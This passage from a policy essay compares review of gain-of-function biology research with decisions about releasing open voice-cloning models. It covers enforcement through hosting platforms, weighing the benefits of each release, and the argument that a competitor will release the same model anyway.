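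The judge would also need a way to enforce its decisions. Hosting platforms are the closest thing open models have to a main funder, and they could ask for a completed review before listing a voice-cloning model. Developers could still publish elsewhere, as privately funded biologists can work outside the federal rules, so this would have more influence on companies that care about their reputation than on people who don't. Publishing the reasons for each decision would at least let other developers learn from it, which they could not do when Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice.

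Under a footnote in the 2026 policy, reviewers should also weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm, but the footnote gives no method for doing so. The 2013 condition about safer methods is easier to apply. In two of the four cases at the department, reviewers asked for changes to reduce the risks but found no safer way to answer the scientists' question.

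The developer of a voice model could examine the benefits of release one at a time in the same way. If the aim is to help people build detectors, sample recordings may be enough. Patients who need a voice on a device that works offline need the model itself, but perhaps not the ability to copy a stranger's voice from a short clip. Researchers who want to study how the model works may need the weights.

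Flu researchers defended their work partly by arguing that nature might produce the same virus anyway, and the natural-evolution condition reflects that argument. Voice developers often say something similar, that a competitor will release the same model. Both arguments are good reasons to prepare. But a laboratory may have to make a virus to study it, while a bank can introduce call-backs without anyone publishing the weights of a new voice model, so the argument justifies release less well than it justifies research.
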